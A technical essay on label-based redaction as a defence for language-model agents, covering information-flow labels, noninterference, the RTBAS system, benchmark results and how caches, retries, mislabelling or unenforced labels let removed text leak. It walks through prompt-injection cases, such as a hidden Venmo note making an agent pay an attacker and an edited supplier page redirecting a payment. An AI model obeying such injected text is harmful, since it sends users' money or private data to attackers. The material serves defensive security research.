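# Label-based redaction for language models: can removed context still leak into the output?

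## Labels, redaction and what it means for redaction to be sound

Label-based redaction is a security technique for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to answer a user's requests and call tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The program attaches a security label to every message it holds. Before the model writes its next reply or tool call, the program chooses a label for that output and removes every message whose label is too restrictive. This should prevent confidential text from reaching people who are not allowed to see it, and prevent text written by strangers from influencing what the agent does.

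Label-based redaction comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates to the 1970s. Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file but, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, not what a program does with the contents afterwards. Information-flow control tries to close that gap by tracking the data through the program.

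### How an agent builds the model's input

The agent program keeps a history, an ordered list of messages. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The history starts with a system message in which the developer sets out the agent's role, followed by the user's request. The program joins the messages into one text and gives it to the model, which produces either a reply or one or more tool calls. The program runs the calls, appends their results to the history, and gives the model the whole updated history for its next output.

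In this example, a user asks a bookkeeping assistant to write to a supplier about invoice 417, and to pay the invoice if it is still open. The model immediately calls two tools, one that looks up the invoice in the company's ledger and one that fetches the supplier's web page of payment details. The ledger record shows that the company has already paid. An attacker has edited the web page to include an instruction for AI assistants to send the money to a different account. The model then writes a summary for later use, saying that invoice 417 needs no further action and that the supplier's page gives new bank details. Apart from the system message, the history now holds the request, the record, the web page and the summary. The next output could be an email to the supplier or a payment.

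All four messages enter the model's input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe generation as sampling the next response from a probability distribution conditioned on every earlier prompt and response, joined end to end. In a standard transformer, this dependence comes from attention. For each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average over that position and the ones before it. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are matrices computed from the tokens and d is a fixed dimension. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so an early token always has some path to a later one.

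Delimiters around the web page, or a warning above it, do not prevent this influence. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) observes that such markers add tokens to the sequence but do not force the attention weights between trusted and untrusted text to zero. The influence may be tiny for most pairs of tokens, but it remains possible.

### Two dangers

Suppose the assistant emails the supplier that the company's books show the invoice as settled. The company keeps its ledger in-house, so private text has reached an outsider. This kind of leak doesn't require an attacker. Zhong and colleagues trace such leaks to ambiguous requests and to tool descriptions. For example, if the description of a flight-booking tool includes an instruction to provide a frequent-flyer number, the model may take one from the history without the user expecting it.

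The other danger is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an attacker makes a small transfer to the user on the payment app Venmo and hides a malicious prompt in the transaction's description. The user later gives the agent a task that requires looking up recent transactions. The tool returns the description unchanged, and the model responds by sending $100 to the attacker, who has not had to break into any system. The edited web page in the bookkeeping example is another attempt at prompt injection.

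Security researchers have long treated these two dangers as mirror images. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching inappropriate destinations, and integrity keeps out information from inappropriate sources. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this idea to Biba. They also note that the symmetry is incomplete, because a program can damage integrity without any outside influence by computing something wrongly. For example, no labelling scheme would catch the error if a model misread 417 as 471 and paid the wrong bill.

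### Labels and how they combine

The simplest useful label has two parts, one marking information as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or private. The relation "flows to", written ⊑, orders the four resulting labels. Public information may move to a private place, and trusted information may move to an untrusted place, but not the reverse. One label flows to another when both parts do. "Untrusted" is the more restrictive mark because it limits how an agent may use the information. An agent may do fewer things based on a stranger's text than on its user's.

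Neither of the labels (trusted, private) and (untrusted, public) can flow to the other. When a program combines data from both, the result needs a label that both can flow to. The least restrictive such label is (untrusted, private), which is called their join and written with the symbol ⊔.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, showed why the join has to be this one. If the inputs could not flow to the label of the result, a system might allow the assignment c := a + b while forbidding c := a, even though the two do the same thing when b is zero. A label more restrictive than necessary would also be inconsistent, because a and b can be combined in any place that may receive them separately. A finite set of labels ordered in this way, with a join for every pair and a lowest element, forms a lattice.

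The four messages of the bookkeeping assistant occupy the four points of the lattice:

| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | (trusted, public) | The user wrote it, and it contains nothing from the ledger |
| Ledger record: invoice 417 paid | (trusted, private) | It comes from the company's own database, which outsiders may not see |
| Supplier's web page | (untrusted, public) | Anyone can read it, and outsiders control its text |
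| Earlier summary | (untrusted, private) | The model wrote it with the record and the page both in its input |

The web page is labelled public here only because the model fetched it based on the request alone. If the model had read the ledger first, its decision to fetch that page could have depended on private data, and the page's label would have to include the ledger's label.

Real deployments often need finer labels than these four, but the reasoning is the same. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an agent system whose labels record who may observe a piece of data and what sources influenced it. If a computation fetches a page from phony.com, the site's name is added to the computation's integrity label. If the computation later tries to write somewhere that accepts only the user's influence, the write fails with an error.

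Designers must also choose what unit of text to label. A message is a convenient unit, but a mail server can fill in an email's sender field while a stranger writes the body. Zhong and colleagues let one message hold several regions with separate labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the choice of unit as an unsolved problem, because token boundaries alone do not show which stretches of text belong together.

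### Label creep

The developer gives each tool a limit, and the agent may call the tool only if the label of the information behind the call flows to that limit. For example, if the limit for emailing the supplier is (untrusted, public), the message may draw on a stranger's words but not on anything private. If the limit for payments is (trusted, private), a payment may depend on the ledger but not on anything a stranger wrote.

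The model could draw on any of the four messages in its input, so its output must carry the join of all their labels. That join is (untrusted, private), which flows to neither limit. The assistant therefore cannot write an email or make a payment without first asking the user, even if the model would have ignored the web page.

Label creep is the tendency of labels to grow more restrictive as a computation goes on, until they block harmless actions. Sabelfeld and Myers describe how early systems that tracked labels at run time had to keep raising the label of a running program, and they judge the approach too restrictive for general use. In ordinary programs, a compiler can avoid this by examining the source code and proving that a statement never depends on a secret, but a language model has no source code of that sort to examine.

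The problem therefore arises early in agents. *SPA* (2026) describes how FIDES, an agent security system by Costa and colleagues, labels its planner's context by combining the labels of everything the planner has been exposed to. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context label can quickly become too restrictive when labels pass through model calls. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 test tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, and found that treating a tool call as private whenever the context contained any private data led to needless confirmation requests in about 30% of the tasks. People who face many such requests may begin to approve them without reading them.

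Removing messages is attractive because a message that never enters the model's input need not enter the join. Without the web page and the summary, the remaining labels join to (trusted, private), so the assistant may use the payment tool. Without the record and the summary, they join to (untrusted, public), so it may write the email. Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, automates the choice of which messages to remove. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern instead gives untrusted text only to a second model without tools, so the model that plans and calls tools never reads it. Redaction has a harder starting point because the history already mixes the different kinds of text.

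### Noninterference

To say whether removal works, one needs a definition of influence that does not depend on anyone's impression of what the model was attending to. Computer security has had one since 1982. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a computer as a machine that receives commands from several users, changes state, and shows each user some output. They then imagined deleting, or purging, every command from one group of users and running what was left. The group does not interfere with another user if the purge makes no difference to what that user sees:

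output to u after w = output to u after purge(w)

Here w is a sequence of commands, and the equation must hold for every w. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of commands that create, change or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

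Rushby (1992) interprets the condition as an experiment in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. The observer submits an action, looks at the output, and tries to work out whether the hidden commands took place. In a secure system, the observer can never tell from the output. In the bookkeeping example, the observer is the supplier, who sees only public outputs, and the hidden inputs are the record and the summary. The test is whether deleting both would change the email.

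Later work usually compares two runs that differ only in their hidden inputs. For example, one ledger shows an invoice as paid and the other shows it as unpaid, and the supplier must be unable to tell from the company's message which ledger was used. This test agrees with the earlier definition if both the existence and the wording of a hidden message count as hidden. If only the wording may vary between runs, the test is easier to pass, because a system could reveal that the ledger had an entry for invoice 417 without revealing what the entry was. A definition of "looks alike" therefore has to specify whether a message's existence is hidden, particularly when a redactor leaves a visible marker where it removed text.

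Either way, the condition concerns all possible runs. An engineer who finds no trace of the ledger in one email has learned very little about whether it holds, because a different ledger might have produced a different email.

The 1982 definition assumes that the same commands always give the same output. A language model samples its replies, so two runs on an identical history can differ by chance. Requiring only that both histories allow the same set of possible replies would rule out almost nothing, because nearly every reply has some probability after any history unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Sabelfeld and Myers warn about leaks through probabilities, which are dangerous when an attacker can repeat a computation many times. Suppose the assistant ends its email with "no action needed on our side" in 60% of runs when the ledger shows the invoice as paid, and in 20% when it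 does not. A single email would not prove which case holds, but a supplier who collected ten independent replies could tell the two cases apart about nine times in ten.

The probabilistic form of noninterference therefore compares distributions. Write H ∼ₙ H′ when two histories look alike to an observer who sees everything whose label flows to n. Group together all outputs that look alike to this observer. The requirement is that, whenever H ∼ₙ H′,

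Pr(output falls in q | H) = Pr(output falls in q | H′)

for every such group q. Garby and colleagues give this as the standard definition, and then prove a somewhat weaker one for their own system that lets hidden inputs affect whether a run finishes.

The same equation covers prompt injection, with a different observer. Let n be (trusted, private), so that the observer sees the payments but nothing untrusted. The web page and the summary are now the hidden inputs. If the equation holds, no change an attacker makes to the page can alter the probability of any payment.

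### What "sound" means

Redaction is sound if its output labels ensure that, for every observer, any two histories that look alike to that observer give the same distribution over the outputs the observer can see. Sound redaction isn't necessarily useful, since deleting the entire history is also sound. When Zhong and colleagues removed all private data in their 37 tasks, the agent completed only 35% of them.

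Soundness also doesn't stop a model from guessing. With the record gone, the assistant may still write that the invoice has probably been paid, because most invoices are. This is not a violation if the assistant would write it equally often whatever the ledger contained. Alpay and Alpay make a similar allowance in a lemma about secret strings. If a defence removes every copy of a string from the input, the chance that the string appears in the output is at most the chance that the model invents it. Goguen and Meseguer went further, stating that their approach does not address people who infer secret facts from information they are allowed to see.

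AgentSecBench provides a different kind of evidence, a measured attack rate. It plants exact marker strings in text that the model should not act on or disclose, and counts how often two small Qwen3 models repeat them. A repeated marker proves a failure, but Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that finding none does not prove security, because a paraphrase of the secret would not be counted. The rate also depends on the attacker. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that GPT-Red, an automated attack system built by OpenAI, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

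Garby and colleagues offer both a proof and test results. Their computer-checked noninterference theorem covers every program in their agent language. They also ran their agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The two failures do not refute the theorem, so they must lie outside what it covers. The other 1,294 runs could not have established the theorem, because it applies to every program in the language.

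The theorem and the benchmark both depend on the labels. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated their policy. In one test case, however, text the user had written contained a possible injection. RTBAS did not track it, because the user's text carried a trusted label and was therefore allowed to steer the agent.

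## How a system chooses a label and removes messages above it

Before a program can remove messages by label, it has to choose the label. If the bookkeeping assistant chooses (trusted, public), every tool accepts its output, but the model receives only the system message and the user's request. If it chooses (untrusted, private), the model receives everything, but neither the email tool nor the payment tool accepts the output without the user's approval. RTBAS repeats this choice before every output. Zhong and colleagues based its design on the observations that an output usually depends on only part of the history and that models usually still work when the rest is missing.

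### The algorithm

For each round of tool calls, RTBAS goes through six steps.

1. A component called the screener reads the whole history and marks the messages that the next output needs.
2. The program joins the labels of the marked messages, starting from the lowest label, (trusted, public). Call the result ℓ.
3. A component called the redactor compares every message's label with ℓ. It keeps the message if the label flows to ℓ. Otherwise it puts a placeholder, written ◊, where the message stood.
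4. The model reads what is left and writes its tool calls.
5. For each call, the program looks up the tool's limit. If ℓ flows to the limit, the call runs. If it does not, the program asks the user, and skips the call if the user refuses.
6. The program appends the tool's result to the history. The result's label is the join of ℓ and the label that the tool itself supplied.

After the calls finish, the program screens and redacts again before the model writes its reply to the user. The reply is then added to the history with its own label ℓ.

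The redactor uses only labels, not the screener's marks. A message that the screener did not mark as relevant therefore stays in the input if its label flows to ℓ. Keeping it adds no restriction, because the output already has a label at least as restrictive. A marked message always stays, because its label is included in the join ℓ and so flows to ℓ.

Step 6 adds ℓ to the result because the decision to make a call can depend on restricted data. The program adds ℓ even after the user has approved a call that exceeded the tool's limit, because approval allows only that one call and doesn't loosen the restrictions on the data behind it.

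A model can also write several calls at once, and they all share one label ℓ. If an assistant wrote the email and the payment in the same round, the label would need to cover the information behind both.

In the second version of the preprint, from February 2025, line 16 of the printed algorithm builds a redacted history, but line 17 passes the unredacted one to the function that writes the reply. This is most likely a slip of notation, because Zhong and colleagues declare elsewhere that the function takes redacted messages, and line 16 would be pointless if it did not. But implementing the algorithm as printed would break the scheme. The model could copy the ledger record into a reply labelled (trusted, public), and the assistant could later email that reply to the supplier without asking anyone.

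### The bookkeeping assistant, step by step

At the start, the history holds only the system message and the request, both trusted and public. The screener marks the request, ℓ is (trusted, public), and the two lookups run. The record enters the history as (trusted, private) and the page as (untrusted, public). The summary draws on both, so it enters as (untrusted, private).

What happens next depends on which messages the screener marks. As before, the email tool's limit is (untrusted, public) and the payment tool's limit is (trusted, private).

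| Messages marked | ℓ | Messages removed | Email | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (trusted, public) | Record, page, summary | Runs | Runs |
| Request, record | (trusted, private) | Page, summary | Needs approval | Runs |
| Request, page | (untrusted, public) | Record, summary | Runs | Needs approval |
| Request, record, page | (untrusted, private) | None | Needs approval | Needs approval |
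| Request, summary | (untrusted, private) | None | Needs approval | Needs approval |

Suppose the assistant handles the payment first and the screener marks the request and the record. The redactor removes the web page, which contains the attacker's instruction, and the summary, which mentions the new bank details. The model reads that the company has already paid, so it has no reason to call the payment tool.

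Whether the program has to ask the user before sending the email depends on what the email says. The model can ask the supplier to resend invoice 417 after reading only the request, so that email goes out at once. To tell the supplier that the company has paid, the model needs the record, so the program has to ask the user first.

Suppose instead that the invoice is still open. The model needs the private, trusted record for the amount and the public, untrusted page for the account number. Their labels join to (untrusted, private), the top of the lattice. Every label flows to the top, so the redactor removes nothing. The model again sees the attacker's instruction and the summary, which the screener never marked.

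The model may well write a payment to the attacker's account at this point. The program will stop the call and ask the user, because (untrusted, private) does not flow to the payment tool's limit. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on whether the user notices the wrong account number. With only four labels, one private message and one untrusted message are enough to turn redaction off completely.

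Finer labels, which list the sources that influenced each message, reduce this problem. The join for the payment would then list the ledger and the supplier's site, and the redactor would still remove pages from unrelated sites. It would keep the supplier's page because the payment needs it, and the summary because it was influenced by the same two sources.

### How the screener decides what is relevant

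Zhong and colleagues built two screeners, one of which is a second language model they call an LM-judge. The program puts numbered markers around each region of the history (a message or a separately labelled part of one) and prompts the judge to list the regions the next step depends on. It gives the judge its instructions twice, once in the system message and once at the end (prompt sandwiching). It also forces the judge to answer through a tool call, which guarantees a well-formed list.

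The other screener measures attention, which requires an output, but it has to run before the model writes its real output. RTBAS therefore has the model first write a draft from the full, unredacted history. A classifier estimates which regions the draft depended on, the redactor removes messages accordingly, and the model writes the real output from what remains. The program then discards the draft.

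For each input token i and output word o, the classifier starts from a score that approximates how much the model's prediction of o would change without i:

A(i, o) = L(o, input) − L(o, input without i) ≈ Σ |a · ∂L/∂a|

L is the model's loss on the word o, which is high when the model gave that word a low probability. The sum runs over every attention head in every layer. Heads are parallel attention calculations, each with its own weights. In each term, a is the weight that the head gives to token i when the model produces o. Computing the difference exactly would mean running the model again for every input token, which the approximation avoids. The derivative ∂L/∂a measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by a estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The absolute value keeps only the size of that effect, not its direction.

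Commercial models such as GPT-4o do not expose their attention weights, so the scores come from a small open model that reads the same input and draft. The main experiments used Phi-3-Mini. Zhong and colleagues first tested the idea with a smaller model, OPT-125m, on 3,424 pairs of a tool call and a piece of input, after scaling the scores so that the highest in each input was 1. When the call did not depend on the input, 74% to 86% of the scores fell below 0.2. When it did, 14% fell below 0.2 for calls written by GPT-4o and 44% for calls written by Claude, so a cut-off at 0.2 would have missed many of the real dependencies in Claude's calls.

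Another 2,416 examples show that when the agent followed an injected instruction, the scores moved sharply away from the user's prompt and towards the tool result that contained the injection. So if the supplier's page hijacks the draft, the classifier is likely to mark the page as relevant. The payment's label then becomes untrusted, and the program asks the user before it sends any money.

For each region, the classifier uses the region's share of the total score, its average score relative to its length, and four quantiles. A two-layer LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in order, then gives a yes or no on whether each region is relevant. Zhong and colleagues trained it on data from 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it reached 85% accuracy on the training data and 81% on test data. The 81% is less impressive if most regions were irrelevant, because a classifier that always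 answered "no" would then also score well.

The classifier did less well in a later independent test. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained it on prompts from open-source programs and tested it on programs outside the training data. It scored between 72.9 and 74.1 on four models in Macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to finding the inputs an output used and finding those it ignored. Reporting every input as used scores about 47. The researchers also planted unique names, numbers and links in prompts, and collected 476 outputs that repeated the planted text word for word. The classifier found only 42% to 77% of these clear dependencies, depending on the model.

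Xu and colleagues were comparing RTBAS with their own tool, and they tested single prompts instead of long agent histories. Still, missing a quarter or more of verbatim copies is a poor result for a component that decides what a model may read. In RTBAS, the immediate effect of such a miss is to make the agent less useful. If the classifier overlooks the ledger record, the redactor may remove it, and the model has to work without it. Zhong and colleagues maintain that screener mistakes cannot compromise security, because the redactor enforces whatever label the screener produces.

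Removal can also confuse the agent that reads the remaining text. *RTBAS* relies on models coping with gaps, but *SlotGuard* (2026) describes how placeholders can cause errors in Open-VibeGuard, a tool that searches for patterns such as social security numbers and replaces each match with a coded string. An agent may assume the string marks a value that nobody has supplied, or copy it into a command or web address where it does not fit the syntax. RTBAS usually replaces longer stretches of text, so agents would probably make different mistakes. For example, the bookkeeping assistant might look up invoice 417 again because it can no longer see the first result.

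### Results against prompt injection

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS in early 2025 on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge. They labelled text from outside sources as untrusted and required trusted information for tools with serious side effects. They set these labels for each application as a whole, without looking at individual attacks.

| AgentDojo suite | User tasks | Attack cases | Untrusted data, for example | Protected tool, for example |
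|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 144 | Notes on transactions | Send money |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | Hotel reviews | Book a hotel |
| Slack | 21 | 105 | Web pages | Add a user |
| Workspace | 40 | 240 | Shared documents | Change the calendar |

The attack cases add up to the reported total of 629, which comes from pairing each user task with each attack in its suite. The user tasks add up to 97, but the preprint's text gives 79.

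These tests had no user to approve calls, so the program skipped every call that exceeded a tool's limit. The results probably understate how many tasks a real user could complete with RTBAS. They also don't account for the risk that a real user approves an attack by mistake.

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy, with little loss of task success compared with an undefended agent under the same attacks. The loss was less than 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention classifier. Without attacks, the losses were larger, at 10% and 7.4%. The difference is probably smaller under attack because attacks also make the undefended agent fail at the user's task. The figures without attacks are therefore the better guide to how much task success RTBAS loses in normal use.

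The results behind those averages differ widely between applications. In the travel and workspace suites without attacks, RTBAS completed more tasks than any other method, and about 5% more than the agent with no defence. Zhong and colleagues point out that these suites are well suited to finer integrity labels and a more precise policy. That would explain why the program blocked few useful calls, but not why the agent would complete more tasks with text removed than with it left in. Perhaps GPT-4o did better with less clutter in its input.

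In the Slack suite, success without attacks fell to 33% with the classifier and 22% with the judge, less than half of the average across suites. Many Slack tasks ask the agent to read a website and act on it, for example by posting a summary to a channel. A better screener wouldn't help, because the agent needs the untrusted text to do the task. Zhong and colleagues regard such tasks as inherently unsafe without a user's approval, since a summary that repeats an injected instruction could spread it to everyone who reads the channel. Their security judgement seems right, but it means the method offers little automation for one of the most common things people want an agent to do.

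RTBAS roughly doubles the time and money needed to run the agent. On the banking tasks, the average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the classifier and 9.7 with the judge, and the average price from 1.5 cents to 2.8 and 3.2 cents. The classifier needs the draft as well as the final output, and the judge has to read the history before each new message. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting a smaller model write the draft, but their early attempts to use small local models as general-purpose screeners did not go well.

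### Results on accidental leaks

To test confidentiality, Zhong and colleagues used 37 tasks of their own: 12 with Venmo, 12 in flight booking and 13 in shopping on Amazon. Each task begins with an earlier conversation that may already contain private data, such as a passport number or a list of past orders. People judged which of the agent's tool calls should have required the user's confirmation. A good system asks for confirmation only on those calls.

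| Approach | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all private data, never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| RTBAS with the judge | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with the classifier | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The preprint swaps the definitions of these two rates. It describes the false positive rate as the share of cases in which the system fails to detect a leak, and the false negative rate as the share in which it wrongly reports one. Under those definitions, a system that asks before every call would miss leaks in 29.7% of cases, which is impossible. The numbers make sense only with the usual meanings, where a false positive is an unnecessary question and a false negative is a failure to ask a necessary one. The preprint's discussion of the results also uses these meanings.

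Even with the usual meanings, a false negative here is not necessarily a leak. The system that removes all private data has the highest false negative rate in the table, although its model never sees anything private. Its false negatives are tasks such as booking a flight with a stored credit card, where the agent should have asked permission to use the number but went ahead without the number. The other rates are all fractions of 37 tasks, so RTBAS with the judge asked needlessly in three tasks and failed to ask in four. One more mistake would have moved either rate by almost three percentage points.

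When the user refused every request for confirmation, the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the judge and 43% with the classifier, compared with 35% when the program removed all private data. A human expert who made the tool calls and decided when to ask could have finished 15 tasks without confirmation. RTBAS completed all but one of those, which it lost because it had marked an old booking as relevant to a new flight search.

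With the user's approval, the system can complete most of the remaining tasks. When the user always agreed, the system that asked before every call completed 91% of tasks. On Venmo tasks, Zhong and colleagues report completion rates of 83% and 75% for their two screeners when the user agrees to everything, compared with 83% for asking every time. For a payment app, then, RTBAS mainly reduces the number of questions, and the user still has to answer some.

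Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each label named exactly the right categories of private data. This matters when the user reads the label before approving a call, because someone may be happy to share a credit card number with an airline but not a social security number. The judge named the exact set 70% of the time, and the classifier 57%. Assuming that every call leaks everything, which requires no screener, was right 56.7% of the time, almost as often as the classifier.

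### Wrong labels

All of these results assume that the labels on incoming messages are correct. Zhong and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that supplying the labels will probably burden developers. RTBAS adds to that burden by treating any region without a label as trusted and public.

Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping assistant forgets to label the tool that fetches web pages. The supplier's page then enters the history as (trusted, public). This label can flow to every other label, so the redactor can never remove the page, even if the screener correctly decides that it is irrelevant. The attacker's instruction is in the model's input for every payment, and the program makes the resulting payment without asking anyone. A default of (untrusted, private) would avoid this, but it would block many harmless calls until the developer had labelled everything.

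The AgentDojo case from the workspace suite, in which the user's own text contained a possible injection, works in the same way. No one had forgotten a label. The preprint's abstract claims that RTBAS prevents all targeted attacks, but the evaluation claims only that it prevents all attacks that violate the policy. The narrower claim does not cover this case, because an instruction inside trusted text does not violate the policy, whatever it makes the agent do.

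Users often paste other people's words into their requests, such as a supplier's letter that they want the assistant to deal with. RTBAS can label parts of a message separately, so an interface could mark the letter as untrusted and the user's own sentence as trusted if it can tell them apart. It usually can't when both are plain text in a chat box.

Structured data is easier to label, but developers can still mislabel it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an email tool could mark the subject and body as untrusted and the sender field as trusted, because the sender field has a strict format. The email address does have a strict format, but the display name next to it is free text that the sender chooses. If a developer labelled the whole field as trusted, a stranger could put a short instruction in the display name.

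### Labels that the program does not enforce

A correct label is also useless if the program doesn't check it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a worker's email. Organisations can give emails sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" and set up data loss prevention policies that should keep Copilot from using them. In early 2026, Copilot's chat feature summarised some of these emails anyway.

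According to a Microsoft service notice, which Windows Central quotes from the news site BleepingComputer, Copilot was summarising emails even though they had a sensitivity label and the customer had configured a policy. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its code, detected the problem on 21 January and began to deploy a fix in early February. The error affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, but that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in the sent folder, including messages other people had written.

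The labels and policies were right, but the software did not apply them to two folders. This failure did not require an attacker or a clever inference by the model. The equivalent in RTBAS would be a redactor that skipped some messages in the history. The model would still read those messages, even if the screener were perfect and a proof about the algorithm were correct.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's defence that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. The article replies that this misses why organisations use such labels. Microsoft's point about access is fair, since the people who asked for summaries could have opened the emails themselves, but it does not settle where the information can go next. A summary is new text, and if the program does not copy the email's label onto it, a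 worker can paste it into an unmarked document that no policy protects.

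## What removal guarantees for one model call, and how serving systems can break it

The Copilot error let a model read text that the software should have withheld. When a redactor works correctly, the guarantee for a single model call is strong and its proof is short. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so it holds even for a network that nobody can interpret.

### The single-call argument

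Suppose the program fixes a label ℓ before it looks at the history. Write R(H) for what remains of a history H after redaction at ℓ, and M for the model, which turns an input text into a probability distribution over outputs. Take two histories, H and H′, that differ only in the messages the redactor removes. Then

R(H) = R(H′), and therefore M(R(H)) = M(R(H′)).

The second equation holds because the model gives the same distribution whenever it receives the same text.

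When the bookkeeping assistant writes to the supplier at (untrusted, public), the redactor removes the ledger record and the summary. The model then receives the same text whether the ledger shows invoice 417 as paid or open, so each possible email has the same probability in both cases. The joint distribution of a thousand replies is also the same, so a supplier who collects them learns nothing about the ledger. Similarly, edits to the supplier's web page don't change the probability of any payment made at (trusted, private).

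This is enough for soundness. Consider an observer who sees everything whose label flows to n. The output has label ℓ, so the observer sees it only if ℓ flows to n. In that case, the label of every message the redactor kept also flows to n, so any two histories that look the same to the observer give the model the same input.

The argument would hold even if an attacker had trained the model to disclose every secret it reads. No instruction to the model can give the same guarantee, because the model may not follow it.

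### Running the program once per level

Removing inputs to guarantee noninterference is older than language models. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run an ordinary program once for each security level. Each run produces only the outputs at its own level and receives a default value in place of any input whose level does not flow to its own.

In their example, a script in a webmail page copies the user's email into the address of a banner image, so requesting the image sends the email to the image's owner. The request is a public output, so it comes from the public run, where the script receives JavaScript's "undefined" value instead of the email. The owner therefore learns nothing.

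Label-based redaction amounts to one of these runs, with the placeholder as the default value. A full version for the bookkeeping assistant would call the model four times, once per label, and take the email from the (untrusted, public) run and the payment from the (trusted, private) run. No screener would have to read the history to choose a label, a choice that can itself reveal removed text.

But the runs may contradict each other. The email run might ask the supplier to resend invoice 417 while the payment run treats the invoice as settled. Devriese and Piessens prove that their method doesn't change the behaviour of an already secure program, as long as the program terminates. Their theorem covers a deterministic language, and it helps little with a model that samples its replies and would have used the ledger if it had been available.

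Tool calls need extra care because they act on the world and return a result. Devriese and Piessens let the run at such an operation's own level perform it, while higher runs wait for the result and reuse it. Otherwise, a user might have to answer the same confirmation box several times. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, later developed a finer-grained version that also allows declassification, the deliberate release of secret data.

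Running the levels one after another generally multiplies the running time by the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. Devriese and Piessens found that some JavaScript programs even ran faster this way, because different runs could wait for different inputs at the same time.

Hiding secrets from someone who can measure timing also requires that a lower run never wait for a higher one. RTBAS breaks this rule because its screener reads the whole history, including private messages, before the model writes a public email. If a longer ledger record slows the screener, the email goes out later. Zhong and colleagues exclude this leak by assuming the attacker has no knowledge of timing.

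### What the argument requires

The single-call result depends on four conditions:

1. The label does not depend on the removed text.
2. The placeholders are identical in both histories, in number, position and wording.
3. The removed text has no other route into the output.
4. The model computes its output afresh from what remains, or at least with the same distribution as if it had.

A marker such as "412 characters removed" fails the second condition because it reveals the length of the ledger record. The plain ◊ in RTBAS hides the length but still reveals how many messages the redactor removed. Leaving no marker would hide the count too.

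A summary written from the record before redaction would break the third condition. So would a tool that lets the model look the record up again, and so would some safety checks on the finished reply. Suppose that, without the record, the model generates "paid" as the invoice's status in 70% of replies and "open" in the other 30%. To prevent leaks, a developer adds a filter that compares each reply with the ledger, blocks any that states the true status, and has the model generate another. Every reply that gets through then states the false status, so a supplier who knows about the filter can work out the true one.

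Garby and colleagues found a related weakness in CaMeL, an agent system that tracks labels inside its interpreter. The interpreter runs within an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, a leak that many security definitions allow. But the outer loop doesn't track labels, so repeated attempts can disclose the whole secret one bit at a time.

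The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook, because the software that runs the model often works hard to avoid fresh computation.

### How a cache keeps a trace of deleted text

In each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. The keys help set the attention weights, which later tokens use to average the values. A server stores these keys and values in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

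In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. That layer's output mixes in earlier tokens, and the model computes the second layer's keys and values from it. From the second layer up, then, a token's cache entries depend on the text before it. If the server deletes only a secret's entries, the entries of later tokens still depend on the secret.

A toy model with two layers shows the effect. Its input has three tokens, each represented by one number. The first is the secret, which is +1 if the ledger shows the invoice as paid and −1 if it shows it as open. The second is a full stop, and the third is the place where the model writes its reply. Both start at 0. Each layer adds to each token's number the average of the numbers for that token and all earlier ones. If the third token ends at x, the model writes "settled" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which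 is 50% when x is 0.

Suppose the invoice is paid. In the first layer, the server stores 1 for the secret and 0 for the full stop. The full stop averages these two values and adds the average to its own value of 0, so it enters the second layer at 0.5, which the server also stores. The server then deletes both of the secret's entries before the third token arrives. In the first layer, the third token averages only zeros and stays at 0. In the second, it averages the full stop's 0.5 with its own 0 and ends at 0.25. If the invoice is open, the third token ends at −0.25.

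| Cache used for the reply | Chance of "settled" if paid | Chance of "settled" if open |
|---|---|---|
| All entries kept | 78% | 22% |
| Secret's entries deleted | 56% | 44% |
| Full stop recomputed without the secret | 50% | 50% |

Deletion has reduced the leak but not removed it. A supplier who collected about a hundred independent replies could tell 56% from 44% roughly nine times in ten. If the model had only one layer, the leak would disappear, because the full stop's first-layer entry is 0 in both cases.

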